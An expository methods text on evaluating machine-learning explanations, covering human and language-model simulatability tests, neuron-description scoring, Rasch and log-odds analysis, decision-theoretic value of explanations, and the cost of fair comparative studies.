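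Researchers should measure the effort that tasks and explanations require separately from the decisions people make. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that one earlier failure occurred because one task was too easy and the explanations for the harder task, questions from a law school admission test, were too complicated. Both suggestions may be correct, but if researchers are free to call a task easy or an explanation hard after seeing the results, the account could fit any result. De Jong made the same objection to inferring cognitive load from test scores.

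The rival reading is that most explanations do not help, and that mazes are an exception because a maze's solution is easy to check once found. Nobody can check a prediction about a ten-year loan that way. At best, an explanation might reveal that the model used a wrong figure or ignored something important, and people may miss even that. In the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's weights corrected its far too high price less than people who could not, even though the weights showed why the price was too high.

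Both readings predict that an ordinary bar chart will do little to help a loan officer, but they differ on whether a clearer chart would help more. An experiment could settle this by presenting the same attributions in easy and hard forms, on a task where no explanation can prove the answer. If the easy form reduced overreliance, as the highlighted path did, extrinsic difficulty would partly explain the poor average. Until someone shows this, the rival reading is the safer assumption for feature attribution in lending or diagnosis, while the cost-benefit account has good support for tasks where the explanation lets people verify the answer.

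## Tests in which language models stand in for people

Crossed experiments need many participants. Six explanation methods, five models and four sets of texts make 120 combinations. With about thirty people for each combination, as in Colin and colleagues' study, a researcher would need about 3,600 people. Doctors and other specialists cost more and have less time. Some researchers therefore give the explanations to a large language model, such as GPT-4, and measure how well it predicts the outputs of the model they want to explain. A language model used this way is called a simulator.

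### The three phases of ConSim

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a classifier's internal activity. For example, if a classifier guesses people's occupations from short biographies, one of its concepts might respond most strongly to "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth". The explanation would list those words and show that the concept counts in favour of "dentist".

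The simulator, which was usually GPT-4o-mini, goes through three phases:

1. In the initial phase, it receives a description of the task. In some versions it also receives the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it receives 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. In some versions it also receives the concepts behind each prediction.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations of these, because they would give the answers away.

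The score is the share of the classifier's outputs that the language model predicts correctly. Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers chose texts so that the classifier classified only half of them correctly. They used versions of the test without explanations as controls.

The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation method and other settings, and cost about $7. With 20 predictions for each combination, it produced roughly 490,000 predictions, compared with about 24,000 made by Colin and colleagues' participants.

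Scores from different classifiers are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each setting as a ballot that ranks the methods, and counted how many head-to-head contests each method won. This prevents an easy classifier from inflating a method's result. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each text by adding concepts and never subtracting them, came first. Two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. The rankings were similar when the researchers repeated part of the experiment with two versions of Google's Gemini.

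### Comparisons with people

People may rank the methods differently even if three language models give similar rankings. Poché and colleagues did not run their test on people, and they concede that there is "no actual proof" that the results would be similar.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) has been cited as evidence that language models can respond as people do. The study gave seven language models the tasks from an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, in which an app judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some explanations gave the cause of the app's decision, and others described what would have changed it. The models rated how helpful 16 explanations were, predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases and reported their confidence. Their answers reproduced most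 of the original conclusions, but the results varied between models and depended on whether a model's earlier answers stayed in its prompt.

This gives some support to using simulators to compare two broad kinds of explanation, but ranking six ways of extracting concepts is a different problem. People can also give high helpfulness ratings to explanations that don't help them predict anything.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares people and language models more directly, and its results are less encouraging. A model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answer, either in a chain of thought written step by step before answering or in a justification written afterwards. People and language models then predicted the first model's answer to a related question, first without the explanation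 and later with it.

The accuracy of 28 student volunteers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 answers in each round, the margin of error is around five points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The two language models in the same role gained far more accuracy, about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1.

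Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. For one set of questions about GPT-4, GPT-4.1 attempted 59.1% without the explanations and got 82.6% of those right, which gives an overall score of 48.8%. With GPT-4's chains of thought, it attempted 79.9% and got 86.8% of those right, for a score of 69.3%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, the scores would have been about 69% and 79%, and the gain would have shrunk from 20 points to 10. (Some other rows of the results cannot be correct, because they show more questions answered correctly than attempted.)

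The explanations also seem to have helped people and language models on different types of question. When other language models had written the related questions, people's accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points, while GPT-4.1's rose by 15 to 21. When the related questions included extra background facts, people gained 6 points and GPT-4.1 only 1 or 2. The figures for people are rough, since each type of question had only 100 answers. GPT-3.5 agreed with people on only about 60% of individual predictions and GPT-4.1 on about 57%, where random guesses would agree on half.

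### Predicting without the explanation

A simulator can also do well without using the explanation. To predict whether a classifier will label a biography "dentist" or "surgeon", it can work out the right label from the biography and predict that.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) looked for this shortcut by repeating the ConSim procedure with four other simulators and six datasets. They also tested feature attributions and rationales (written justifications of a prediction). Concept-based explanations generally raised the scores of three of the four simulators by only one to three points. Attributions reliably raised scores for only one simulator, and rationales for none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations.

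Several further results suggest that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves. In the simplest version of the test, a simulator received only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions, yet it scored above 70% on several datasets. The texts were chosen so that the classifier had mislabeled half of them, which should have prevented such scores, since always giving the true label earns only 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator must match the classifier on at least 20 of every 50 mislabeled texts. Apparently the simulator and the classifier often make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both.

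On IMDB film reviews, the simulators without examples gave the true label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews. They were predicting whether the reviewer liked the film, and the classifier's errors had almost no effect on their answers.

Adding examples or explanations changed few predictions. On average, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of the texts. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 71.2%. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even where the simulator would disagree, generally lowered the scores.

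The simulators may still have used the explanations to some extent. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators were worse at solving the task directly. All four simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. A larger one might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at the classification task itself.

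ConSim addressed this problem by hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". The simulator then had to work out what each class was from the examples and explanations. With the names hidden, the original study found a clear benefit from explanations, which it had not found with the real names.

But an explanation can score well here just by revealing the class names. The 2026 study tested a deliberately empty explanation, which contained only the name of the predicted class and nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions. This made almost no difference when the class names were visible, but when they were hidden, it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation, because it revealed what the codes stood for.

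### Guessable models

The score then mainly reflects how often the simulator can predict the classifier's outputs without an explanation. As with Colin and colleagues' husky and leaf models, explanations can help by very different amounts even when the final scores are similar.

A model can be easy to guess on ordinary cases because it is usually right, yet have high intrinsic difficulty because its mistakes follow no pattern that anyone could describe briefly. Conversely, the last-word model in González and colleagues' study was very hard to guess, even though one sentence explains it.

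Subtracting the score without explanations removes much of the problem, but an explanation can also help a simulator with the task itself. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth tested explanations of three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and the model's answer, and predicted the same model's answer to another question about the passage. The explanations raised the share of exactly correct predictions by this many percentage points:

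| Explanation of the original answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence with key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

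These gains are much larger than those in the ConSim replication, so the simulator must have used the explanations. Here it received them with the question, whereas ConSim withholds them during the evaluation phase.

Most of the benefit was not specific to the model that produced the explanation. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chains of thought to predict the other models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the 24.0 for Llama itself. One of their examples suggests why. Asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, GPT-5-mini at first predicted that the model would answer "1890". After it was given the chain of thought, which noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. This hint is about the passage, so it would help predict the answer of any model that reads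 carefully.

The table also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of form. A sentence helped much more than separate words, but it also contains more text. The fluent rewriting was supposed to preserve the selected evidence, but it may have dropped wording that the simulator needed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes highlights of single words, interacting pairs of words and interacting longer passages. To compare these types fairly, a researcher would have to give each the same number of words. Training a small model from scratch on each type would also help, because the model would start without the knowledge that makes the shortcut possible.

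### Descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers use a similar test on single parts of a language model, either neurons or features. A neuron is one unit of the network, and a feature is a pattern across many neurons, much like ConSim's concepts. Each has an activation for every word of a text, a number that measures how strongly it responds to that word.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an automatic procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One language model receives texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of the neuron, such as "words about loans". A second model receives only the description and some texts, and estimates the neuron's activation for each word. The description's score measures how closely these estimates follow the real activations.

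A low score can have at least three causes:

- The neuron has no short description. It might respond to words about loans, the names of rivers and the commas in dates.
- The describing model missed the pattern. It might write "numbers" for a neuron that responds only to debts in dollars.
- The scoring model could not apply a correct description. It might fail to recognise the "ironic remarks about money" that activate the neuron.

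The difficulty is intrinsic if no short description exists, and extrinsic if a model misses the pattern. If the scoring model misses a pattern such as irony, the result may not apply to people, who might recognise it easily.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of the procedure at a time. *FADE* (2025) reports better descriptions when the describing model was larger and more capable, or had more examples in its prompt. Since the features were the same, some of the earlier difficulty was extrinsic. The paper also replaces the single score with four measures: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Together they assess the description itself, how the feature reacts to instances of the described concept, and whether the feature influences the model's outputs. According to *FADE*, methods that rely on one measure, such as the simulation score, often give incomplete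 or misleading descriptions. For example, the description "words about loans" could score well for a feature that also responds to rivers if the test texts are all about banking.

ConSim also tests the effect of changing only the description. Poché and colleagues labelled the same concepts either with the five words that activated them most or with a label proposed by OpenAI's o1 model, and the word lists ranked higher. In the 2026 replication, such lists also beat labels written by a language model in five of six versions of the test. Some of these versions hid the class names, so the lists may have done better partly by revealing those names.

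High scores also need a control. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, but its neurons still respond more to some words than to others, because each word enters the network as different numbers. A description such as "responds to the word 'bank'" could therefore be accurate for one of them. A researcher can run the whole procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the network and compare the scores. If the descriptions of the copy's neurons score nearly as well, the original descriptions reveal little about what the network learned in training.

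### Memory, time and attention

Much of the extrinsic difficulty people experience comes from limits that language models don't share. In ConSim, the examples and explanations from the learning phase stay in the prompt while the simulator makes its predictions, whereas Hase and Bansal's students had to rely on memory in the forward test. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues varied their simulators' memory, but a simulator "with memory" could consult a complete record of its earlier cases and answers, which a person relying on recall can't do.

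Tests with language models also don't measure how long people take. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, additional concepts slowed people down without making them significantly less accurate. A language model's accuracy would not show that slowdown, and its running time is no substitute because it depends on the hardware and the amount of text.

A text prompt also does not test what people notice on a screen, such as the two highlight colours that helped participants in Lai and colleagues' study. ConSim's prompts express a concept's importance in symbols or words, so a designer could not use them to choose between colours.

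Presentation does affect how well simulators predict. In the 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues moved each explanation next to its text, replaced symbols such as "++" with words and asked for one prediction at a time. Scores rose significantly in eight of ten versions of the test. Putting related information together is also the usual way to reduce split attention in people. But the researchers made all three changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown, and a layout that helps a simulator may help people more, less or not at all. CoXAM is a better starting point for predicting such effects because it accounts for forgetting and the time people spend.

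A language model is useful for checking an explanation's content before a study with people. If a capable language model cannot predict the outputs of the model being explained, and the explanation doesn't help, the explanation may well lack the necessary information. If the language model predicts well with the explanation but people do badly with it, the information is probably there, and the researcher can look for the problem in the presentation or in what the participants already know.

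## How to compare explanation methods fairly

In the earlier example, one research group's participants predicted 88% of a simple model's outputs with method A, and another's predicted 66% of a complex model's outputs with method B. Suppose a third research group tests both methods on both models, along with control groups who see examples of each model's decisions but no explanations.

| | No explanation | Method A | Method B |
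|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 80% | 88% | 86% |
| Complex model | 55% | 58% | 66% |

The two published scores differ by 22 points, mostly because of the models. Without explanations, people already score 25 points higher on the simple model. Method A adds 8 points there and method B adds 11 on the complex model, which narrows the gap by 3:

88 − 66 = (80 − 55) − (11 − 8) = 22

So the method with the lower published score produced the larger gain. But comparing these gains is also unfair, because they come from different models. The fair comparisons are within each row, where both methods explain the same model. A leads by 2 points on the simple model, and B leads by 8 on the complex one. A bank with the complex model should choose B, and a bank with the simple model has little reason to prefer either.

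### Percentage points and log-odds

In percentage points, B seems to help almost twice as much on the complex model (11 points) as on the simple one (6). But people who already score 80% can gain at most 20 points, so a small gain may be a large share of what was possible. Statisticians often deal with this by converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% becomes 0, and a score of 80%, a ratio of 4, becomes 1.39.

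Log-odds give more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* compares a rise from 55% to 65% with one from 85% to 95%. Both are 10 points, but the first removes less than a quarter of the errors and the second removes two-thirds. In log-odds, they are worth 0.42 and 1.21. The methods' gains look like this on the two scales:

| | Simple model | Complex model |
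|---|---|---|
| Method A | 8 points, or 0.61 | 3 points, or 0.12 |
| Method B | 6 points, or 0.43 | 11 points, or 0.46 |

In log-odds, B helps about equally with both models. A helps much less with the complex model on either scale.

The reversal between the methods also remains after the change of scale. A scores higher than B on the simple model and lower on the complex one, and any scale that preserves the order of the scores will preserve both facts. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes. If a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

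Log-odds of the raw scores do not show whether B's gain is constant, because they ignore guessing. On a question with two possible answers, a person who knows nothing is right half the time. If people know some answers and guess the rest at random, a score of 55% means that they know only 10%, and a score of 66% means 32%. B's gain in the log-odds of the share known is 0.54 on the simple model and 1.44 on the complex one, so B again seems to help more with the complex model.

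A researcher therefore shouldn't claim that a method works better for complex models if the claim depends on one scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, which addresses a similar problem in drug combinations, recommends log-odds as the default for results with a lower and an upper limit, and reporting results on at least two scales when the right one is uncertain.

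### What the control score shows about a model

The control scores of 80% and 55% measure how well people can predict the models from examples and prior knowledge. They only partly indicate intrinsic difficulty.

A high control score is much more informative than a low one. If people reach 80% accuracy without any explanation, the model must be easy to convey at that accuracy, though not necessarily at 95%. A low score doesn't show that a model is hard to convey, because a model can be as hard to guess as González and colleagues' last-word model and still take only one sentence to explain.

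The best score that people reach with any explanation is a closer guide to how hard a model is to convey. In the example, this is 88% for the simple model and 66% for the complex one, a difference of 22 points. The two published scores differ by the same amount because each research group used the better method for its model. This gap can't be used to compare the methods, but it is a reasonable first estimate of how much harder the complex model is to convey. The estimate could change, since a third method might raise the 66%.

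### The Rasch model

Averages like those in the table also depend on which cases people answer. If one officer predicts seven out of ten easy cases correctly and another predicts seven out of ten hard ones, the second has probably understood the model better. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests, adjusts for this. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

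log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If her ability is 1 above the difficulty, her chance is 73%, and if it is 1 below, her chance is 27%.

Researchers can estimate the difficulties without knowing anyone's ability. Take everyone who got exactly one of two questions right. For a person of ability θ, the odds that it was the first question are

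e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁)

Ability cancels out. If 75 of these people got the first question right and 25 got the second, the odds are 3 to 1, so the second question is harder by ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers can cancel out question difficulty the same way when they compare people.

*Beyond Literacy* (2026) calls this separability a distinctive feature of the Rasch model, and uses the model to measure how well people read charts. The questions' difficulties ranged from −2.38 to 2.36, so a person with an ability of 0 would have a 92% chance of answering the easiest question correctly and a 9% chance of answering the hardest correctly. With a range this wide, the choice of test cases could easily affect scores more than any difference between explanation methods.

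The separation works only if the same questions are hard for everyone. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, warn that estimates of difficulty and ability may change with the set of respondents and questions. For example, credit analysts and loan applicants may find different decisions surprising. If so, a difficulty estimate from one group doesn't apply to the other. Intrinsic difficulty likewise depends on the audience.

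The Rasch model also assumes that people of very low ability get almost everything wrong, which is false when they can guess. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a fuller version that adds a minimum chance of success for each question and lets questions differ in how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Estimating these extra quantities requires more answers.

### Interactive and static explanations

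In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) used a one-parameter model of this kind to test whether people understand a machine learning model better when they can choose what to ask. They trained a random forest to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and recruited 200 people online.

Participants first predicted the income class of several people by intuition. In the learning phase, they made a prediction for a new case, saw the model's output with explanations, and then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the case. Finally, they predicted the model's outputs for the original cases without help.

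Both groups had access to the same kinds of explanation, such as the most important attributes, changes that would reverse the prediction, and the effect of changing one attribute alone. The static group saw all of them at once in a written report. The interactive group clicked on questions and saw only the answers to those. (Participants could not type their own questions.)

The two groups had similar scores for intuition, but the interactive group scored higher on the final test (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the interactive group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the static group about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in their scores on the altered cases during the learning phase, their confidence, or how well they felt they understood the model.

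The model was the same for both groups, so the difference is extrinsic. Its cause is less clear, because the interactive group could also read less. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that choosing questions makes people think harder and that the full report may overwhelm them. A third group that received a short fixed report would help separate these possible causes.

The Rasch adjustment may have contributed little to the result. When everyone answers the same cases, the Rasch model ranks people exactly as a count of their right answers would, and Mindlin and colleagues compared the groups with a test that uses only ranks. The adjustment matters more when people answer different cases, such as when each person sees a random selection.

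The exclusions are a bigger concern. Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. Among others, they dropped people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random attribute the researchers had added, which played no part in the predictions. Whether people make that mistake may depend on which explanations they saw. The filter could therefore have removed different kinds of people from the two groups, even though the researchers had assigned the groups beforehand.

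A later, smaller study found no benefit from conversation. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could also question a chatbot, and the other could read a fixed page of questions and answers.

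The chatbot group scored 50% on questions about the model's behaviour, and the other group scored 47%. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result substantially. But the reported test implies a margin of error of about 12 points, so the chatbot could still have a useful benefit or do moderate harm. The two studies are compatible if Mindlin and colleagues' interactive group gained mainly from having less to read, since both of Kruschel and colleagues' groups saw the same charts.

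Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121. Kruschel and colleagues say they cannot tell whether participants had learned where the model goes wrong or just knew when people like to cycle. They plan to add a group without assistance in the full study, which would show what the chatbot and the fixed page contribute.

### One formula for models and methods

The Rasch model can include further terms. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* adds one for the examiners in medical exams, so that students don't suffer for having had strict ones. *autopsych*, a tool for analysing tests, adds an effect for each group of students and an interaction between group and question, which shows whether a question favours girls, for example. The same approach suits a crossed design of models and explanation methods:

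log-odds of a correct prediction = θ − b − m + g + h

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the test case, m is the difficulty of guessing the model, g is the general benefit of the explanation method, and h is the extra benefit or harm of using that method with that model. The control condition has g = 0 and h = 0. If the simple model is the reference point, it has m = 0 and h = 0.

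For an average person and an average case, the invented table gives θ − b = 1.39, the log-odds of the 80% control score. The other values are:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| m for the complex model | 1.19 |
| g for method A | 0.61 |
| g for method B | 0.43 |
| h for method A with the complex model | −0.48 |
| h for method B with the complex model | 0.03 |

A's score on the complex model is 1.39 − 1.19 + 0.61 − 0.48 = 0.33 in log-odds, or 58%. The −0.48 term means that A loses most of its benefit on the complex model. B's total benefit on that model is 0.34 log-odds higher than A's, which is the difference in their extrinsic difficulty. The term m measures only guessability, not intrinsic difficulty, because it comes from the control scores.

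The formula cannot correct for a badly designed experiment. If the people who saw method B were already more able, their advantage will look like a benefit of B, so researchers have to assign people to methods at random. If each model has its own test inputs, m will also include how hard those inputs are, so both models should process the same ones. One person's answers also tend to be similar. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors* describes a way to allow for this by treating the people and the questions as random samples with their own variation.

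### How much could an explanation improve decisions?

When people use explanations to make decisions, researchers also need to know how much improvement was possible, because a gain of two points might be a small part of that or most of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to calculate the largest possible improvement.

Suppose that 70% of applicants repay their loans and a loan officer earns one point for each right decision. If she approved everyone, she would average 0.70. The application form shows whether the applicant has a steady job. Of the 60% who do, 90% repay. Of the 40% who don't, 40% repay. An ideal reasoner who knows these figures approves the first group, rejects the second and averages

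0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. It is the highest average that anyone can reach with the same information. Now suppose that the officer, who sees the form and the model's prediction, approves everyone with a steady job and a random half of the others. She averages 0.74. With an explanation as well, she averages 0.76. The framework then gives three values:

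- The theoretic value is the benchmark minus the score of the best fixed choice, or 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08. It depends on the decision task and the available information, so it is the same for every explanation method.
- The human-complementary value is the benchmark minus what an ideal reasoner could score from the officer's unaided decisions alone, or 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04. It is the part of the theoretic value that she has not already captured.
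- The behavioural value is the change when real people receive the explanation, or 0.76 − 0.74 = 0.02.

The explanation therefore achieved half of the improvement that was still possible. If the human-complementary value had been 0.005, even a perfect explanation would have seemed to fail, and the researcher should have chosen another task.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the prediction. Their proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as useful as another. The main idea is short:

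1. The explanation is calculated by a fixed procedure from the inputs and the prediction.
2. The reasoner has both, so seeing the result of that procedure gives it no new evidence about whether the applicant will repay.
3. Its beliefs stay the same, so its best decision and its expected score do too.

By the same argument, the prediction itself adds nothing if the reasoner has all the model's inputs.

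The ideal reasoner faces neither intrinsic nor extrinsic difficulty. Neither a clear chart nor a muddled one helps it, because it can already extract everything relevant from the application form. If an explanation helps a person who has the same form, it must be because she could not work out, notice or remember everything the form implies. Both difficulties therefore depend on the audience's limits, and a researcher cannot measure them by counting the information in an explanation.

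The result needs several assumptions that real cases often violate. The officer must see every input that the model uses. If the model has access to an applicant's bank statements and she doesn't, an explanation that mentions three missed payments tells her something new. The explanation must also depend only on the inputs and the prediction. (LIME uses random samples, so it doesn't strictly meet this condition, but the randomness has nothing to do with whether the applicant repays and can't help the reasoner either.)

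The framework's most demanding assumption is that the reasoner already knows how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. People in a simulation test are still trying to learn part of this, which is how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. Because the framework assumes that this learning is complete, it measures how much explanations could help with a decision task, not a model's intrinsic difficulty.

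Guo and colleagues also consider people who reason imperfectly. A person who takes in the form's information imprecisely can benefit if the explanation is easier to use than the form. A person who understands the evidence but chooses carelessly can benefit if the explanation helps her judge whether the prediction is right. But someone who knows nothing about borrowers or the model's record has no basis for judging a bar chart, so she needs to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be correct.

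### The medical example and two earlier studies

Guo and colleagues demonstrate the framework on hospital records and chest X-rays, using the decision of whether to perform an invasive biopsy on a patient who may have a heart problem. A biopsy earns 1 point if the patient has the problem and 0 if not, and doing nothing earns 0.5. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the best fixed choice earns, so explanations have room to help.

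Researchers calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each of four kinds of explanation alone. Similar cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but each of the four contained far less information than the full patient records, so a doctor would still have to get most of the relevant information from those records.

The human-complementary value is also about 0.12, so the simulated doctors' decisions capture almost none of the available benefit. Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a set of rules to radiology reports, so the figure may reflect the rules more than how doctors decide. They also had no behavioural value to report. The example shows that the decision could improve, but it provides no evidence that any of the four explanations would improve it.

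The benchmark itself is an estimate. Every X-ray is different, so a computer could memorise the outcome for each one and appear to reason perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the results on data they had set aside. They point out that people who see the original, ungrouped cases could then do better than the estimated upper limit.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with people. In one, on fake hotel reviews, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points, and people's unaided decisions had captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The reanalysis found that those explanations contained little that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, so the poor result is not very surprising.

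On the hotel reviews, heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10), while real heatmaps raised it by 10 points (7 to 13). An uninformative explanation is therefore a useful second control, as in Colin and colleagues' study.

### A recommended procedure

A fair comparison must avoid the four ways of confusing intrinsic and extrinsic difficulty, which make single scores hard to interpret. It must also allow the best method to differ between models, as it seemed to for wine and mushrooms. The following procedure does both.

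1. Test every method on the same models. Use at least two that differ in how hard they should be to explain, and give them the same test inputs where possible. A method that can explain only its own model, like Prototype, needs a separate control group for that model.
2. Assign people at random, and include a control group for each model that studies the same examples for the same time without explanations. Add a group with uninformative explanations if the budget allows.
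3. Measure faithfulness separately, on the cases that participants will actually see or create, and report it beside their scores, because a score alone doesn't show whether people misapplied a faithful explanation or correctly followed an unfaithful one.
4. Give every group the same reading time, or explanations of the same length.
5. Report the results for each model, with the control scores and margins of error, in both percentage points and log-odds. Average across models only if the methods rank similarly on all of them.

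For decision studies, researchers should also estimate the theoretic and human-complementary values before recruiting the main groups. Guo and colleagues suggest first running a pilot without explanations, which can show whether the candidate explanations contain anything people are missing.

### Equal length and equal time

The fourth step can favour one method. Suppose method A produces a complete rule in 30 words, while method B needs 90 words to describe three exceptions. If explanations are limited to 30 words, B has to leave out the exceptions and becomes less faithful. If both explanations must have 90 words, A needs 60 words of padding, which adds extrinsic difficulty that its users would not encounter in practice.

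A third experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how much explanation length can matter. A language model, standing in for people, judged whether another model had learned from toxic comments. It received explanations listing one to five of the other model's internal features. For an ideal reasoner, the explanations stopped gaining value after three features, but the language model kept improving. Its accuracy rose by 2 points with three features and by 4 with five, so limiting every method to three would have halved the measured benefit.

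Giving people equal time with each explanation is usually fairer than making the explanations equally long, because the burden an explanation places on its user is the time it takes. Each method can then use whatever length suits it. But a single time limit also favours some methods. People may absorb a short list in two minutes and need eight for a tree, so testing them after three minutes would favour the list, while testing them after ten might favour the tree.

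The best remedy is to test people at several points, as Colin and colleagues did after 5, 10 and 15 training images, and plot accuracy against study time for each method. The plot shows how long people need with each explanation to reach a given accuracy. This time is D(M, E) in the definition of the two difficulties. If the lines cross, the better method depends on how much time the users have.

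### What it costs

The main drawback is the number of participants needed. In the invented table, B leads A by 8 points on the complex model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 570 answers per group, or 29 people who answer 20 questions each. Detecting A's 2-point lead on the simple model takes about 4,400 answers per group, or 220 people. The true numbers are higher because answers from the same person are not independent. For comparison, Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers in total for five methods and two datasets.

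Showing that the ranking really reverses therefore costs much more than showing that B is better for the complex model. Mindlin and colleagues spent €1,428 on 200 participants and kept just over half. At the same rates, six groups of 220 usable participants, or 1,320 people, would cost around €18,000. Longer studies cost more. For example, Kruschel and colleagues' participants took 74 minutes on average and received £7.46 each plus a bonus of up to £8. Studies with doctors or credit analysts cost far more still.

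A researcher with less money should cut methods before cutting the control groups or the second model. A language model can help screen out methods whose explanations lack the necessary information. Researchers can also reasonably decide in advance that differences of 2 points don't matter. For example, a bank that wouldn't change its software for a 2-point difference doesn't need to pay 440 people to find out whether the difference is real.
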